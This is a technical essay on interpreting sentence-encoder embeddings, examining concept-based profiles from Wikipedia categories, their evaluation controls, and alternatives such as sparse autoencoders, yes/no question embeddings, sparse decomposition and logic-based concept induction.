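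That makes 0.5 too low a bar for the students' results. A fairer comparison would ask a second group to read the text itself, with no concepts, and predict the classifier's choice. If this group also reached about 0.75, the concepts would be a good summary of the text but would reveal little about the encoder that the text doesn't. (The summary could still be useful, since three names are quicker to read than an article.)

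Li and colleagues ran this kind of control, asking factual questions about the inputs to a language model and comparing answers based on its internal vectors with answers based on the input text alone. With Llama 3, the text alone gave an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as the better of the two methods that used the vectors. With Ministral, the text alone did better, at 0.68 against 0.61.

### Testing the names

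Shuffling the concept names is the simplest way to test whether they matter. It would not affect classifiers trained on full profiles, but a human rater's accuracy on a two-way choice should drop to about 0.5.

CES would probably pass that test easily, because a random category rarely has the right subject. A harder test would swap names only between sibling categories, such as Viruses and Bacteria. If raters still matched the classifier as often after the swap, they must have used only the broad subject.

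Researchers have applied both kinds of control to features learned by sparse autoencoders and similar networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a few active features out of many learned ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports a blinded test in which people compared a new text with texts that activate a feature. When the new text had been written for a different, randomly chosen feature, all 16 ratings were "unrelated" or "weakly related". When the new text also activated the feature, 23 of 24 ratings were "indistinguishable" or "closely related".

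*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses stronger distractors. Raters judged how well a label fitted a concept's characteristic words, without knowing where the label came from. Some of the wrong labels belonged to neighboring concepts in a taxonomy, and others had embeddings close to the right label's. Labels written by a language model scored far above both kinds and received one of the top two ratings 79% of the time, compared with 63% for human-written labels. CES needs the same test, especially for sets like depth 3, where many categories have similar names.

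Some popular measures of readability would give the same result after shuffling. One is cognitive load, the number of features two texts share, where a lower number is meant to indicate easier reading. *LDIR* (2025), which describes texts by their similarity to a few hundred anchor texts, reports a load of 14 with 500 anchors and 5 with 200. Oda and colleagues extend the measure from pairs of texts to clusters by counting the questions answered "yes" for every text in the cluster.

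Cognitive load measures how much there is to read. Two CES lists of three concepts can never have a load above 3, even if every name is wrong. *LDIR* calls the choice of a better measure for dense embeddings an open question.

#### Shuffled labels

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a different test, in which researchers train a model on randomly assigned class labels. A good explanation method should explain this model very differently from one trained on the correct labels.

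A basic CES profile would correctly stay the same, because it describes the encoder and not the classifier. But the profile can change if feature selection or the entropy version of selective refinement used the labels. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels and scoring it on new texts would show whether those steps create agreement even when the labels contain no information.

### Predicting what the encoder will do next

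If an explanation teaches people something about a model, they should be able to predict its behavior on new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability. Poché and colleagues' 2025 test has three phases. Raters first learn about the task and perhaps which concepts matter for each class. They then see examples of the model's predictions, sometimes with explanations. Finally, they predict the model's outputs on new texts without explanations, because an explanation of the same text could reveal the model's output.

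The students in the CES test saw the concepts for the text in question, so the test is a reasonable check of whether a profile is readable, but not of whether people learned how the encoder behaves.

Language models have made simulation tests cheap. The main *ConSim* experiment covered 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini as the rater and cost about $7. Explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, but they helped when Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0" so that the rater could not classify the text on its own.

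Hiding the class names also lets an explanation score well just by revealing them. In 2026, Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only states the original name of the predicted class, so raters learn that "Class_0" means "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, although it contains nothing about how the classifier works. A CES concept called Surgeons would have much the same effect.

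When class names were visible, good and bad concepts could get the same score. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" to describe a concept that counted against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where guessing from the text was harder. The raters were all fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of the explanations.

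#### A version for similarity judgments

Similarity judgments are the natural behavior to predict for a sentence encoder. The Wikipedia triplets from the earlier fidelity test would suit this well. One group of raters could see the top concepts of three sentences and predict which of the first two sentences the encoder places closer to the third. Another group would make the same prediction from the sentences themselves.

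Half of the triplets should again be ones where the encoder disagrees with the reference answer. The original set has enough triplets to include 200 encoder errors and 200 correct judgments. With 400 triplets, an observed agreement of 0.65 would have an interval of about 0.60 to 0.70, compared with 0.43 to 0.82 for 20 texts.

A stricter version would follow *ConSim* and hide the concepts in the last phase. People would first study the profiles of other sentences, then predict new judgments from the sentences alone. To succeed, they would have to learn something general about the encoder, such as its tendency to connect marketing with disease through the word "viral".

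Sentences that an encoder treats differently than a person does would make good test items. Opitz and colleagues describe research in which models' similarity scores depended more on shared nouns than on shared predicates, and most search models ignored negation. A person who reads "the vaccine works" and "the vaccine doesn't work" may expect the encoder to separate them. If both sentences came with nearly identical lists of medical categories, that person could correctly infer that it doesn't.

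### Interventions and random controls

Prediction can still succeed through concepts that merely accompany whatever the encoder responds to. An intervention changes one thing and checks whether the result changes as the explanation implies. For CES, one option is to remove the direction of a concept's anchor $\hat c$ from a text's embedding $l$:

$$l' = l - (l \cdot \hat c)\,\hat c$$

If the concept is Viruses, the text's nearest neighbors should then include fewer texts about viruses while staying similar in other respects.

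Removing one concept's direction from an embedding can also change the scores of other concepts. In the three-dimensional example used earlier, removing the Viruses direction from the sentence vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and restoring its length to 1 gives (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The score for Viruses falls from 0.96 to 0, as intended, and Marketing stays at 0.48, but Life falls from 0.36 to −0.36 because its anchor overlaps with the one for Viruses. An experimenter would therefore need to compare the effect of removing a concept with the effects of removing other concepts and random directions.

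*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with controls in which key parts stayed at, or close to, their random starting values during training. The controls scored about as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits a model's knowledge through its features. Even a successful intervention may therefore be weak evidence that the learned features are the right ones.

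Feature descriptions can score well even when the model under study has random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which tokens activate it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell close to chance only when random noise replaced each token's input vector. Features in the random models tended to respond to one specific token, which is easy to describe but shows nothing that the model learned.

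An untrained sentence encoder might also produce plausible CES profiles. "This is now a very contagious virus" shares the word "virus" with the concept Virus taxonomy, so even averaging random word vectors would give the two texts somewhat similar embeddings. Running CES on an untrained encoder would show how many of the sensible-looking concepts come from word overlap alone.

Other experiments do find a difference between trained and random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the raw dimensions of three language models. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and untrained copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68. In two of the three untrained copies, none of the 175 candidates reached the threshold of 0.75. *SAE-Audit* (2026) had a language model name 162 learned features and 162 random directions, then tested the names. The learned features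 did better on every score, though one of the gaps was only 0.76 to 0.71.

A control can also be too weak. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares learned features with an equal number of random ones. It set a rule in advance that its main claim would stand only if the learned features were significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 results. On average, about as many random features as learned ones were active at once (122.6 against 127.8). But the median for the random features was only 50, and 11% of them were never active in the calibration sample, so the two sets still differed in ways that weren't due to training. A random control for CES would need similar matching. If real category names are crowded together in the embedding space, comparing them with anchors spread evenly in all directions would test the effect of crowding as well as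 that of the concepts.

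## Comparing encoders and following a text through a model's layers

The raw vectors of two encoders have unrelated dimensions, so comparing them number by number is uninformative. Their concept profiles can be compared if both encoders use the same category names. Simhi and Markovitch compared three encoders this way: SBERT, the BERT-based encoder that Reimers and Gurevych introduced in 2019; SRoBERTa (all-distilroberta-v1); and ST5 (sentence-t5-large).

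### Two ambiguous names

For "FC Barcelona", SBERT's top concepts are about Spain and Catalonia, while those of SRoBERTa and ST5 are mostly about sport. Both are reasonable, since the football club is also a symbol of Catalonia.

The differences are more serious for "Manhattan Project", the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. ST5's top concepts concern nuclear technology, SBERT's concern New York and theatre, and SRoBERTa's include both subjects. The program was named after Manhattan but had nothing to do with theatre, so SBERT seems to have embedded the phrase based on its first word. Similarly, SBERT's top concepts for a full sentence about bias in AI reflect the word "bias".

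SBERT's training may explain this, since few of its labeled sentence pairs likely required knowing what the Manhattan Project was. But Simhi and Markovitch chose these few examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often SBERT makes such mistakes.

### Checking the profiles in the original space

To check these readings, Simhi and Markovitch used the original embeddings to compare "FC Barcelona" with a phrase about sport and with "politics in Spain", and "Manhattan Project" with "Nuclear bomb" and "New York".

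| Encoder | "FC Barcelona": sport / politics in Spain | Difference | "Manhattan Project": nuclear bomb / New York | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.42 / 0.57 | −0.15 | 0.49 / 0.74 | −0.25 |
| SRoBERTa | 0.40 / 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.36 / 0.34 | +0.02 |
| ST5 | 0.79 / 0.75 | +0.04 | 0.84 / 0.79 | +0.05 |

The support is clearest for SBERT, which has the largest differences and is the only encoder to rank Spanish politics above sport and New York above the bomb. SRoBERTa's near tie on "Manhattan Project" fits its mixed profile.

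ST5's differences look small partly because its embeddings are crowded together. A rough correction is possible. Let $m$ be the average cosine between random texts. If two embeddings of length 1 each have a dot product of $m$ with the mean vector, subtracting the mean from both changes their cosine $c$ to

$$c' = \frac{c - m}{1 - m}$$

For sentence-t5-large, Ren and colleagues' measurements imply that $m$ is about 0.66. ST5's differences then grow from 0.04 and 0.05 to about 0.12 and 0.15, which is similar to SRoBERTa's result for "FC Barcelona". (The 0.66 comes from Wikipedia sentences, and short phrases may have a different average.)

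All of these numbers are consistent with the profiles but confirm them only weakly, because both are based on the same cosine similarity. If categories about New York rank first for a text, the phrase "New York" will probably score high too. The check can still catch some errors. For example, viral marketing ranked high for the virus sentence, perhaps because of its wording, and a plainer phrase such as "advertising" might have scored much lower.

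A more informative test would be to have each encoder search a mixed collection of articles about nuclear weapons and New York for "Manhattan Project". If SBERT returned mostly articles about the city, its profile would have predicted a mistake that matters to users. The test would still rely on cosines, but with articles that weren't used to build the profile.

### Tracing "Government" through BERT and GPT-2

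A transformer computes its token vectors in layers, each revising the vectors from the one before. Simhi and Markovitch used CES to follow the word "Government" through the layers of BERT and GPT-2. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors, scored the average against the concepts, and ranked the concepts by score. They then plotted the ranks of six concepts across the layers. In a post about the method, they did the same for "Manhattan Project" in BERT. A concept that climbs from rank 300 to rank 5 now has only four others closer to the text.

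BERT normally adds a marker token at each end of a text. If the average includes these markers, they can outnumber the word in a one-word text. They would make up a smaller share of the average for a long category name, so short names might score higher for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

#### Which layer the anchors come from

The ranks also depend on where the anchors come from, which Simhi and Markovitch don't specify. One option is to treat each layer as a separate encoder and compute new anchors from it. The definition of CES suggests this, because it uses the same encoder for texts and concepts. The other option is to compute the anchors once, from the final layer, and use them for every layer.

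Fixed anchors can fail badly if two layers arrange the same information differently. In the earlier three-dimensional example, Viruses ranked first for the sentence vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose an earlier layer contains the same information but reorders the coordinates from (x, y, z) to (z, x, y). The sentence vector there is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the same as the final-layer anchor for Marketing.

| Concept | Anchors from the final layer | Anchors from the same layer |
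|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Marketing | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Life | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With final-layer anchors, the sentence would seem to change subject from marketing to viruses between the two layers, although its content had not changed. Anchors from the same layer as the sentence avoid this error because they go through the same reordering.

But they make changes between layers harder to explain. If Politics rises in the ranking for "Government", the model may have changed how it represents "Government", the category name "Politics", or the names that Politics has overtaken. Comparing the anchors with one another at each layer would help distinguish these cases.

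#### The logit lens

An older method, the logit lens, uses fixed reference vectors. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, developed it to see what GPT-2 would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. GPT-2 predicts the next token by multiplying its final vector by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the vector $h^{(k)}$ from layer $k$:

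$$\text{scores}^{(k)} = W h^{(k)}$$

This has the same form as the CES calculation $M \cdot l$, with vocabulary tokens in place of concepts. (The lens also normalizes each vector first, as the model does before its final prediction.)

In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, and later layers gave better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers corrected it to "oregressive". The scores rarely resembled the input token, even in the early layers.

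The method works only if the layers use roughly the same axes. *interpreting GPT* points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, in which case the lens would produce nonsense. This is less likely in transformers because each layer adds a change to its input instead of replacing it, and the usual penalty on large weights encourages many small changes over one big one.

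These tendencies do not always hold. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one text, the lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo before layer 21. The paper attributes part of the problem to representational drift, in which layers may represent the same feature differently. CES with final-layer anchors would face the same problem.

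The logit lens also shows why a trace through GPT-2 is hard to interpret. GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token from its final vectors, so its last vector for "Government" partly describes words that might follow "Government". If concepts about government ranked lower in the last layers, this shift toward prediction might be the reason. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so its concept rankings may change differently from layer to layer.

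#### Unstable ranks in GPT-2

Crowding makes the GPT-2 trace even less reliable. Cosine barely separates random sentences in GPT-2, so differences between concepts may appear only in the third or fourth decimal place. BERT is much less crowded, with an average cosine of 0.549 between random sentences in Parupudi's measurements.

If 706 concept scores are spread evenly over a range of 0.01, a change of 0.001 in one score moves that concept by about 70 places. Over a range of 0.4, the same change moves it by about two. A large jump on a plot of ranks can therefore reflect a tiny change in similarity, so a plot should show the scores as well. Subtracting each layer's mean vector would also help.

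### From old encoders to current ones

Simhi and Markovitch acknowledge that they ran most of their experiments on one encoder. They also did not test whether CES helps people debug an encoder or explain a system's decisions. They want readable embeddings partly for debugging and comparing encoders, but they support the second use only with examples.

Researchers could test both uses by training an encoder on pairs that wrongly link two subjects, such as vaccines and finance. They could then ask people to find the faulty link by comparing the encoder's profiles with those of an unaltered copy. A later paper, *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025), builds concepts into a language model itself so that people can intervene on them.

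The encoders in the CES comparison date from 2019 to 2022, and many newer ones are built from large language models. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) interprets such encoders with a method similar to the logit lens. It multiplies a text's embedding by the language model's token matrix and finds that the highest-scoring tokens tend to be key words of the text. This gives a readable list without a category graph, but the list consists of words and pieces of words, so there is no graph depth to adjust.

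#### Twelve encoders and named emotions

Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) compare twelve encoders in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, using emotions as the named concepts. They trained probes on frozen embeddings for three tasks: predicting how pleasant, energetic and in control a word or short phrase sounds; predicting the strength of eight emotions in single words; and labeling Reddit comments with six emotions or "neutral".

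A probe could do well on the word tasks just by finding a near-synonym in its training data. To prevent this, Ciani and colleagues grouped related words, such as "calm" and "peaceful", using WordNet, a hand-made graph of English word meanings, and kept each group together when they divided the data.

The table gives results for seven of the encoders. The word tasks use $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the probe explains. The comments use F1, which combines the share of the probe's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds. The first three columns of results come from a small neural network and the last from a nearest-neighbor method.

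| Encoder | Three ratings ($R^2$) | Eight emotions ($R^2$) | Comments (F1) | Comments, nearest neighbors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM Embedding v2 | 0.677 | 0.540 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| OpenAI Text Embedding v3 Large | 0.659 | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.437 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 0.657 | 0.524 | 0.574 | 0.525 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 0.638 | 0.499 | 0.600 | 0.575 |
| Sentence T5 XXL | 0.631 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.420 |
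| EmbeddingGemma | 0.603 | 0.524 | 0.590 | 0.546 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.476 | 0.369 | 0.537 | 0.429 |

No encoder is best at everything. Gemini Embedding 001 came first of the twelve on comments but ninth on the word task covering eight emotions. Its lead on comments over EmbeddingGemma, which has only 300 million parameters, was not statistically significant. Sentence T5 XXL, a larger version of the ST5 encoder in the CES comparison, came last on comments but seventh on both word tasks. Comparing encoders on short phrases like "Manhattan Project" may therefore be a poor way to learn how they treat whole sentences.

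The last column is the most relevant to CES. With the neural network, OpenAI's encoder is 0.021 behind Gemini's on comments, but with nearest neighbors it is 0.138 behind. Both encoders apparently contain similar amounts of information about emotion, but that information has less influence on which texts OpenAI's encoder places close together. A concept profile depends on closeness, so it could miss information that a trained probe would find.

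#### Instructions and larger vectors

Some current encoders accept an instruction along with the text, such as a request to represent its emotion. Ciani and colleagues wrote their own instructions for these encoders and note that others might have worked better. The same encoder can therefore give a text different CES profiles, depending on the instruction. With an instruction about emotion, a hostile film review might move away from Films and toward Anger, if the concept set includes Anger. A fair comparison would have to include the instruction and whether the concept names received it too.

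Many newer embeddings are also longer. Several of the twelve encoders produce 4,096 numbers per text, more than the 3,467 categories at depth 3. A profile on those categories can't determine the whole embedding, so the agreement tests would be more informative for these encoders than for one with 768 dimensions.

Researchers can also use named features to compare the models that write texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described the responses of ten leading language models with features from a sparse autoencoder and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than the other nine. Wikipedia's categories would probably have missed this difference, because a model can ask what a user means in a conversation on any topic.

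## Concepts learned from data, asked as questions or derived by logic

A sparse autoencoder learns features from the embeddings, and a person or a language model names them afterwards. Because nobody has to list the concepts in advance, it could detect a habit like clarifying ambiguities. Other methods ask yes/no questions about a text, split its vector into a weighted sum of dictionary words, or use formal logic to name parts of a network. Each of these methods avoids some limit of a category graph but usually requires more resources than CES.

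### Features learned from sentence embeddings

In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wonseok Shin and Songkuk Kim trained an autoencoder on E5-large-v2, which gives each sentence a vector $x$ of 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder computes 12,288 feature values from $x$, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the vector from those 32:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top (x - b)),\, 32\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W z + b$$

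Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Before ReLU is applied, each feature value is a dot product between the shifted embedding and a direction, much like a concept score, except that the directions come from training and have no names at first.

The training data were 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia articles. The rebuilt vectors keep 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. This variance is measured around the average embedding, so the crowding of E5's embeddings does not inflate the figure. A version with a third as many features keeps 91.4%.

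Shin and Kim also report that pairs of features have an average absolute cosine of 0.041, which they take as a sign that the features are distinct. But random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so a low value is weak evidence that each feature stands for one concept.

Most features are very rare. The median feature is active for about one sentence in 100,000, or 38 sentences in the whole collection. If every sentence activates the full 32 features, the average feature is active for about 10,000 sentences, so a small group of common features must account for most of the activations.

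Shin and Kim used GPT-4o-mini to label only the features that overlapped little with the others. For each one, they gave the model the 20 sentences that activated the feature most strongly and asked what the sentences had in common. The model could also answer "Unlabelable". Most of these features received a coherent label, though Shin and Kim don't give the number. Twenty sentences are a good sample for a feature active in 38, but for a common feature they cover only the extreme cases.

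Many of the labels describe things that a topic graph would miss. One feature responds to sentences that introduce a quotation, another to the number 21 and a third to the phrase "there is". A feature named "Rosetta & Rose Entities" groups translation software called Rosetta with Rosemont Elementary school. This suggests that E5 places some texts together because their spelling is similar, which would be useful to know when debugging a search engine.

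Features can also mix meanings. One responds to the football club Ajax, a ship called HMS Ajax and the Greek hero. A reader who saw only the label "Ajax" couldn't tell which of the three a sentence was about, while a category graph has separate categories for football clubs, ships and mythology.

To test the labels, Shin and Kim set individual features of a search query to zero. When they turned off the feature labeled "Industrial Safety" in a query about updated safety guidelines for machinery operators, the top result fell to ninth place and sentences about changes to rules moved up.

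They show only four such cases, and the results of one are mixed. For a query about a record jump at the Olympic trials, turning off a feature for jumping brought up sentences about running and swimming records. But a sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell also moved from fourth place to third, and its cosine similarity with the query rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495. Rebuilding the query from 32 features changes it slightly even with all of them on, which may explain part of the shift. A better comparison would use the rebuilt query as the baseline and also turn off other active features at random.

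Each new encoder requires training a new autoencoder on millions of embeddings and checking thousands of labels. Because training starts from random weights, even a second run on the same encoder may produce different features.

### Yes/no questions at several levels

The question-based embeddings of Oda and colleagues have readable dimensions from the start, and they come at several levels of detail, as categories do. The procedure has four steps:

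1. Sort 6.8 million texts into 40 groups using an ordinary encoder, then split each group into five, three times over.
2. For each group, have GPT-4o-mini write ten questions that its texts should answer with "yes" and other texts with "no".
3. Remove near-duplicates, keeping the questions that best separate the groups.
4. For each question, have a language model answer it for 100 texts, and train a small network to predict these answers from the ordinary embedding.

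Because of the last step, every question is also a probe of an existing encoder, whereas a concept score measures only how close a text is to the concept's name. Each probe has about 8,200 parameters but only 100 training examples, so some of the answers are probably unreliable.

The method produces 861 questions at level 2, 3,462 at level 3 and 13,914 at level 4. The first two figures are close to the 706 and 3,467 categories at depths 2 and 3 of Simhi and Markovitch's graph. But a category's depth depends on editors' links, while a question's level depends on how many times the procedure had split the texts before generating the question. The level is therefore closer to information content, which also depends on how much text a concept covers. It has a similar weakness, because a subject with many texts in the collection will tend to get more questions.

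Links between questions at neighboring levels resemble is-a links. A language model turns each question into a statement, and a second model estimates which statement in the parent group it most strongly entails. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the lower questions entailed the linked question above with a probability over 50%. Oda and colleagues used the same model to choose the links and to check them, so the true share may be lower. One of their examples links a question about whether the information relates to health or medical conditions to a higher one about "physical or anatomical concepts", but an article on health insurance would get a "yes" for the first and probably a "no" for the second.

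The links are meant to reduce cognitive load, which is the number of "yes" answers that two texts share. Oda and colleagues replace each shared question with the one a level above it and count the different questions that remain. In the example with the health question, two texts about low blood pressure share four "yes" answers, which this method reduces to two.

Fewer and more general questions are easier to read but capture less:

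| Dimensions | Similarity ratings | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 questions | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Best ordinary encoder in the comparison | 85.9 | 43.1 | 58.0 |

Level 3 uses a quarter as many questions as level 4 and comes within half a point of it on similarity ratings. Search results are much worse at every level, and even BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scores 43.2. A search often depends on a specific name or number, which a general question can't capture.

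Oda and colleagues also compared equal numbers of questions from different levels. When the small network needed a probability of at least 70% to answer "yes", general questions did better than specific ones, particularly in small sets. With a 30% threshold, there was little difference. If the same is true of categories, a small concept set should come from near the root, since most narrow categories will be irrelevant to any given text.

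The questions cover more than topics. One asks whether a text is meant to explain a concept or process, and another asks whether it describes no alarming or unsafe conditions. But building them takes a lot of computation. Level 4 alone required about 1.4 million answers from a language model, while CES only has to encode each category name once. Oda and colleagues inspected only samples of the questions and acknowledge that a fuller human evaluation is still needed.

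### Splitting a vector into named parts

Sparse decomposition uses a fixed list of names, as CES does, but looks for a few concepts whose vectors add up to the embedding. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, developed the best-known version for CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in one space. Let $z$ be the embedding to explain, and let the columns of $C$ be the embeddings of the concept names. Ideally, one would find the smallest set of concepts that rebuilds $z$ to a chosen accuracy, but with 15,000 candidates there are far too many sets to try. SpLiCE solves an easier problem:

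$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert C w - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds a vector from a few directions, but it has to learn those directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) draws the same contrast between SpLiCE and a related method for CLIP that learns its dictionary.

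Two overlapping concepts show how the weights differ from concept scores. Suppose the anchors are (1, 0) for Viruses and (0.8, 0.6) for Disease outbreaks, so their cosine is 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. One text points in the same direction as Viruses, and another lies halfway between the two anchors.

| Text | Score: Viruses | Score: Disease outbreaks | Weight: Viruses | Weight: Disease outbreaks |
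|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Halfway between | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The first text scores 0.80 on Disease outbreaks only because the anchors for Disease outbreaks and Viruses are similar. Disease outbreaks has a weight of zero, since Viruses already explains the whole vector. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where synonyms in a vocabulary can make almost all the cosines positive, so that too many concepts appear to be present.

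SpLiCE does not allow negative weights because most concepts have no meaningful opposite. "Tiger", for example, has none, although "night" can serve as the opposite of "day". In the earlier three-dimensional example, an exact sum needed a weight of −1/3 for Life. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, SpLiCE would instead give weights of 0.83 for Viruses, 0.08 for Marketing and 0 for Life, and the rebuilt vector would have a small error.

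#### When near-synonyms trade places

Sparse weights can be much less stable than scores. Suppose two anchors have a cosine of 0.98, as COVID-19 pandemic in Europe and COVID-19 pandemic in Asia might. If a text's vector moves from the first anchor to the second, each score changes by only 0.02, but the entire weight moves from the first concept to the second. To reduce this problem, Bhalla and colleagues removed concepts until no two had a cosine above 0.9. A CES concept set could use the same filter.

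Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, found this instability when they applied the method to text embeddings. They studied prompts for image classification, such as "A photo of a {class}", before and after training tuned them. On average, only 1.6 of a prompt's top ten words stayed in the top ten. For a class of satellite images called "Annual Crop Land", "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops".

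The strange words may reflect a real change in the prompt. However, Kamiya and colleagues point out that similar words can replace one another in the solution, and that their list of 10,000 common caption words may have few terms for satellite images. The top ten words they report are also only part of the explanation. Rebuilding a tuned prompt to a cosine similarity of 0.98 took about 450 words, more than anyone would read, and they did not test how well the top ten work alone.

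#### A comparison with random directions

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the decomposition with 15,000 random directions in place of the named concepts, a control missing from the CES experiments. The random directions often matched the original embeddings about as well in cosine similarity, but the named concepts gave much better image classification. No dictionary can preserve everything in an embedding with only 5 to 20 concepts active at a time, so the choice of directions matters.

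This is evidence that named concepts capture something random ones don't, although the test is biased toward named concepts. The classifier assigns each image to the class whose name has the closest embedding, and a vocabulary of common words includes many class names or near-synonyms. Accuracy on ImageNet, whose classes include many animal species, rose substantially when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary.

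They attribute the poor cosine match to details in CLIP's vectors that carry no meaning. Gaps in the vocabulary are another possible cause.

They also tested the concepts by setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in portraits. Accuracy in detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. This is stronger evidence than Shin and Kim's search examples because it measures both the intended effect and a side effect over a whole dataset.

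Most of this evidence concerns images. Adding up concepts makes sense only if an encoder represents a text roughly as the sum of its parts, and Bhalla and colleagues tested this on captions. They joined two captions, embedded the result and approximated that embedding with a weighted sum of the two captions' separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity between the approximation and the actual embedding was 0.88. CLIP's text encoder may differ from a sentence encoder, but the same test would be easy to run on all-distilroberta-v1.

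SpLiCE solves a separate problem for every input, so two similar images can get different concepts. Peirone and colleagues instead train one mapping for all inputs. Like CES, it starts from the input's cosines with all the concept names, and a small network then lowers the values for concepts that seem irrelevant. Part of the training objective keeps the similarities between images the same after the mapping, which is close to the definition of fidelity used here for concept profiles. This idea could be added to CES, but CES would then need training.

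### Naming parts of a network by logic

Like CES, concept induction takes its concept names from Wikipedia's hierarchy, but it chooses them by logical reasoning. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. Because this evidence comes from images, it may not carry over to sentences.

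One study tried to name each of the 64 units in a late layer of a neural network. It ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded each unit's highest activation. Photographs that produced at least 80% of that value formed the unit's positive set, and those that produced at most 20% formed its negative set. For one unit, the maximum was 10.90, so positive examples had an activation of at least 8.72 and negative examples had one of at most 2.18.

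Human annotators had already marked the objects in every photograph, and a program linked these objects to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. A reasoning program then searched for a description that fits the positive set but not the negative one. It writes its descriptions in a description logic, a formal language for classes and the relations between them. If $K$ is the background knowledge, $P$ the positive set and $N$ the negative set, the ideal description $E$ satisfies

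$$K \models E(p) \text{ for all } p \in P, \qquad K \not\models E(q) \text{ for all } q \in N$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". A description can combine classes, as in "mountain and bushes", which a single category name in a CES profile often can't do. The best description for the unit in the example was "crosswalk".

When no description is perfect, the program picks the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all examples that the description sorts correctly. This measure can be misleading when positive examples are scarce. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a description that fits no example at all has a coverage of 0.99. One unit received the label "plank, casserole" with a coverage of 0.998, but only 3.75% of new images of planks and casseroles activated it.

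#### The 80% confirmation threshold

The method therefore requires new images. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the unit. (This threshold is separate from the 80% of maximum activation that defines the positive set.) "Crosswalk" passed, with 165 of 186 images (88.7%) activating the unit.

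The earlier *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter test, in which an image counts only if it reaches 80% of the unit's maximum activation. The reported figures don't fit that description. Under this test, 91% of the crosswalk images in a further sample would have reached 8.72, making their average activation at least 7.9, but the reported average is 4.17. The 2024 version leaves out this condition, so the test probably counts much weaker activations.

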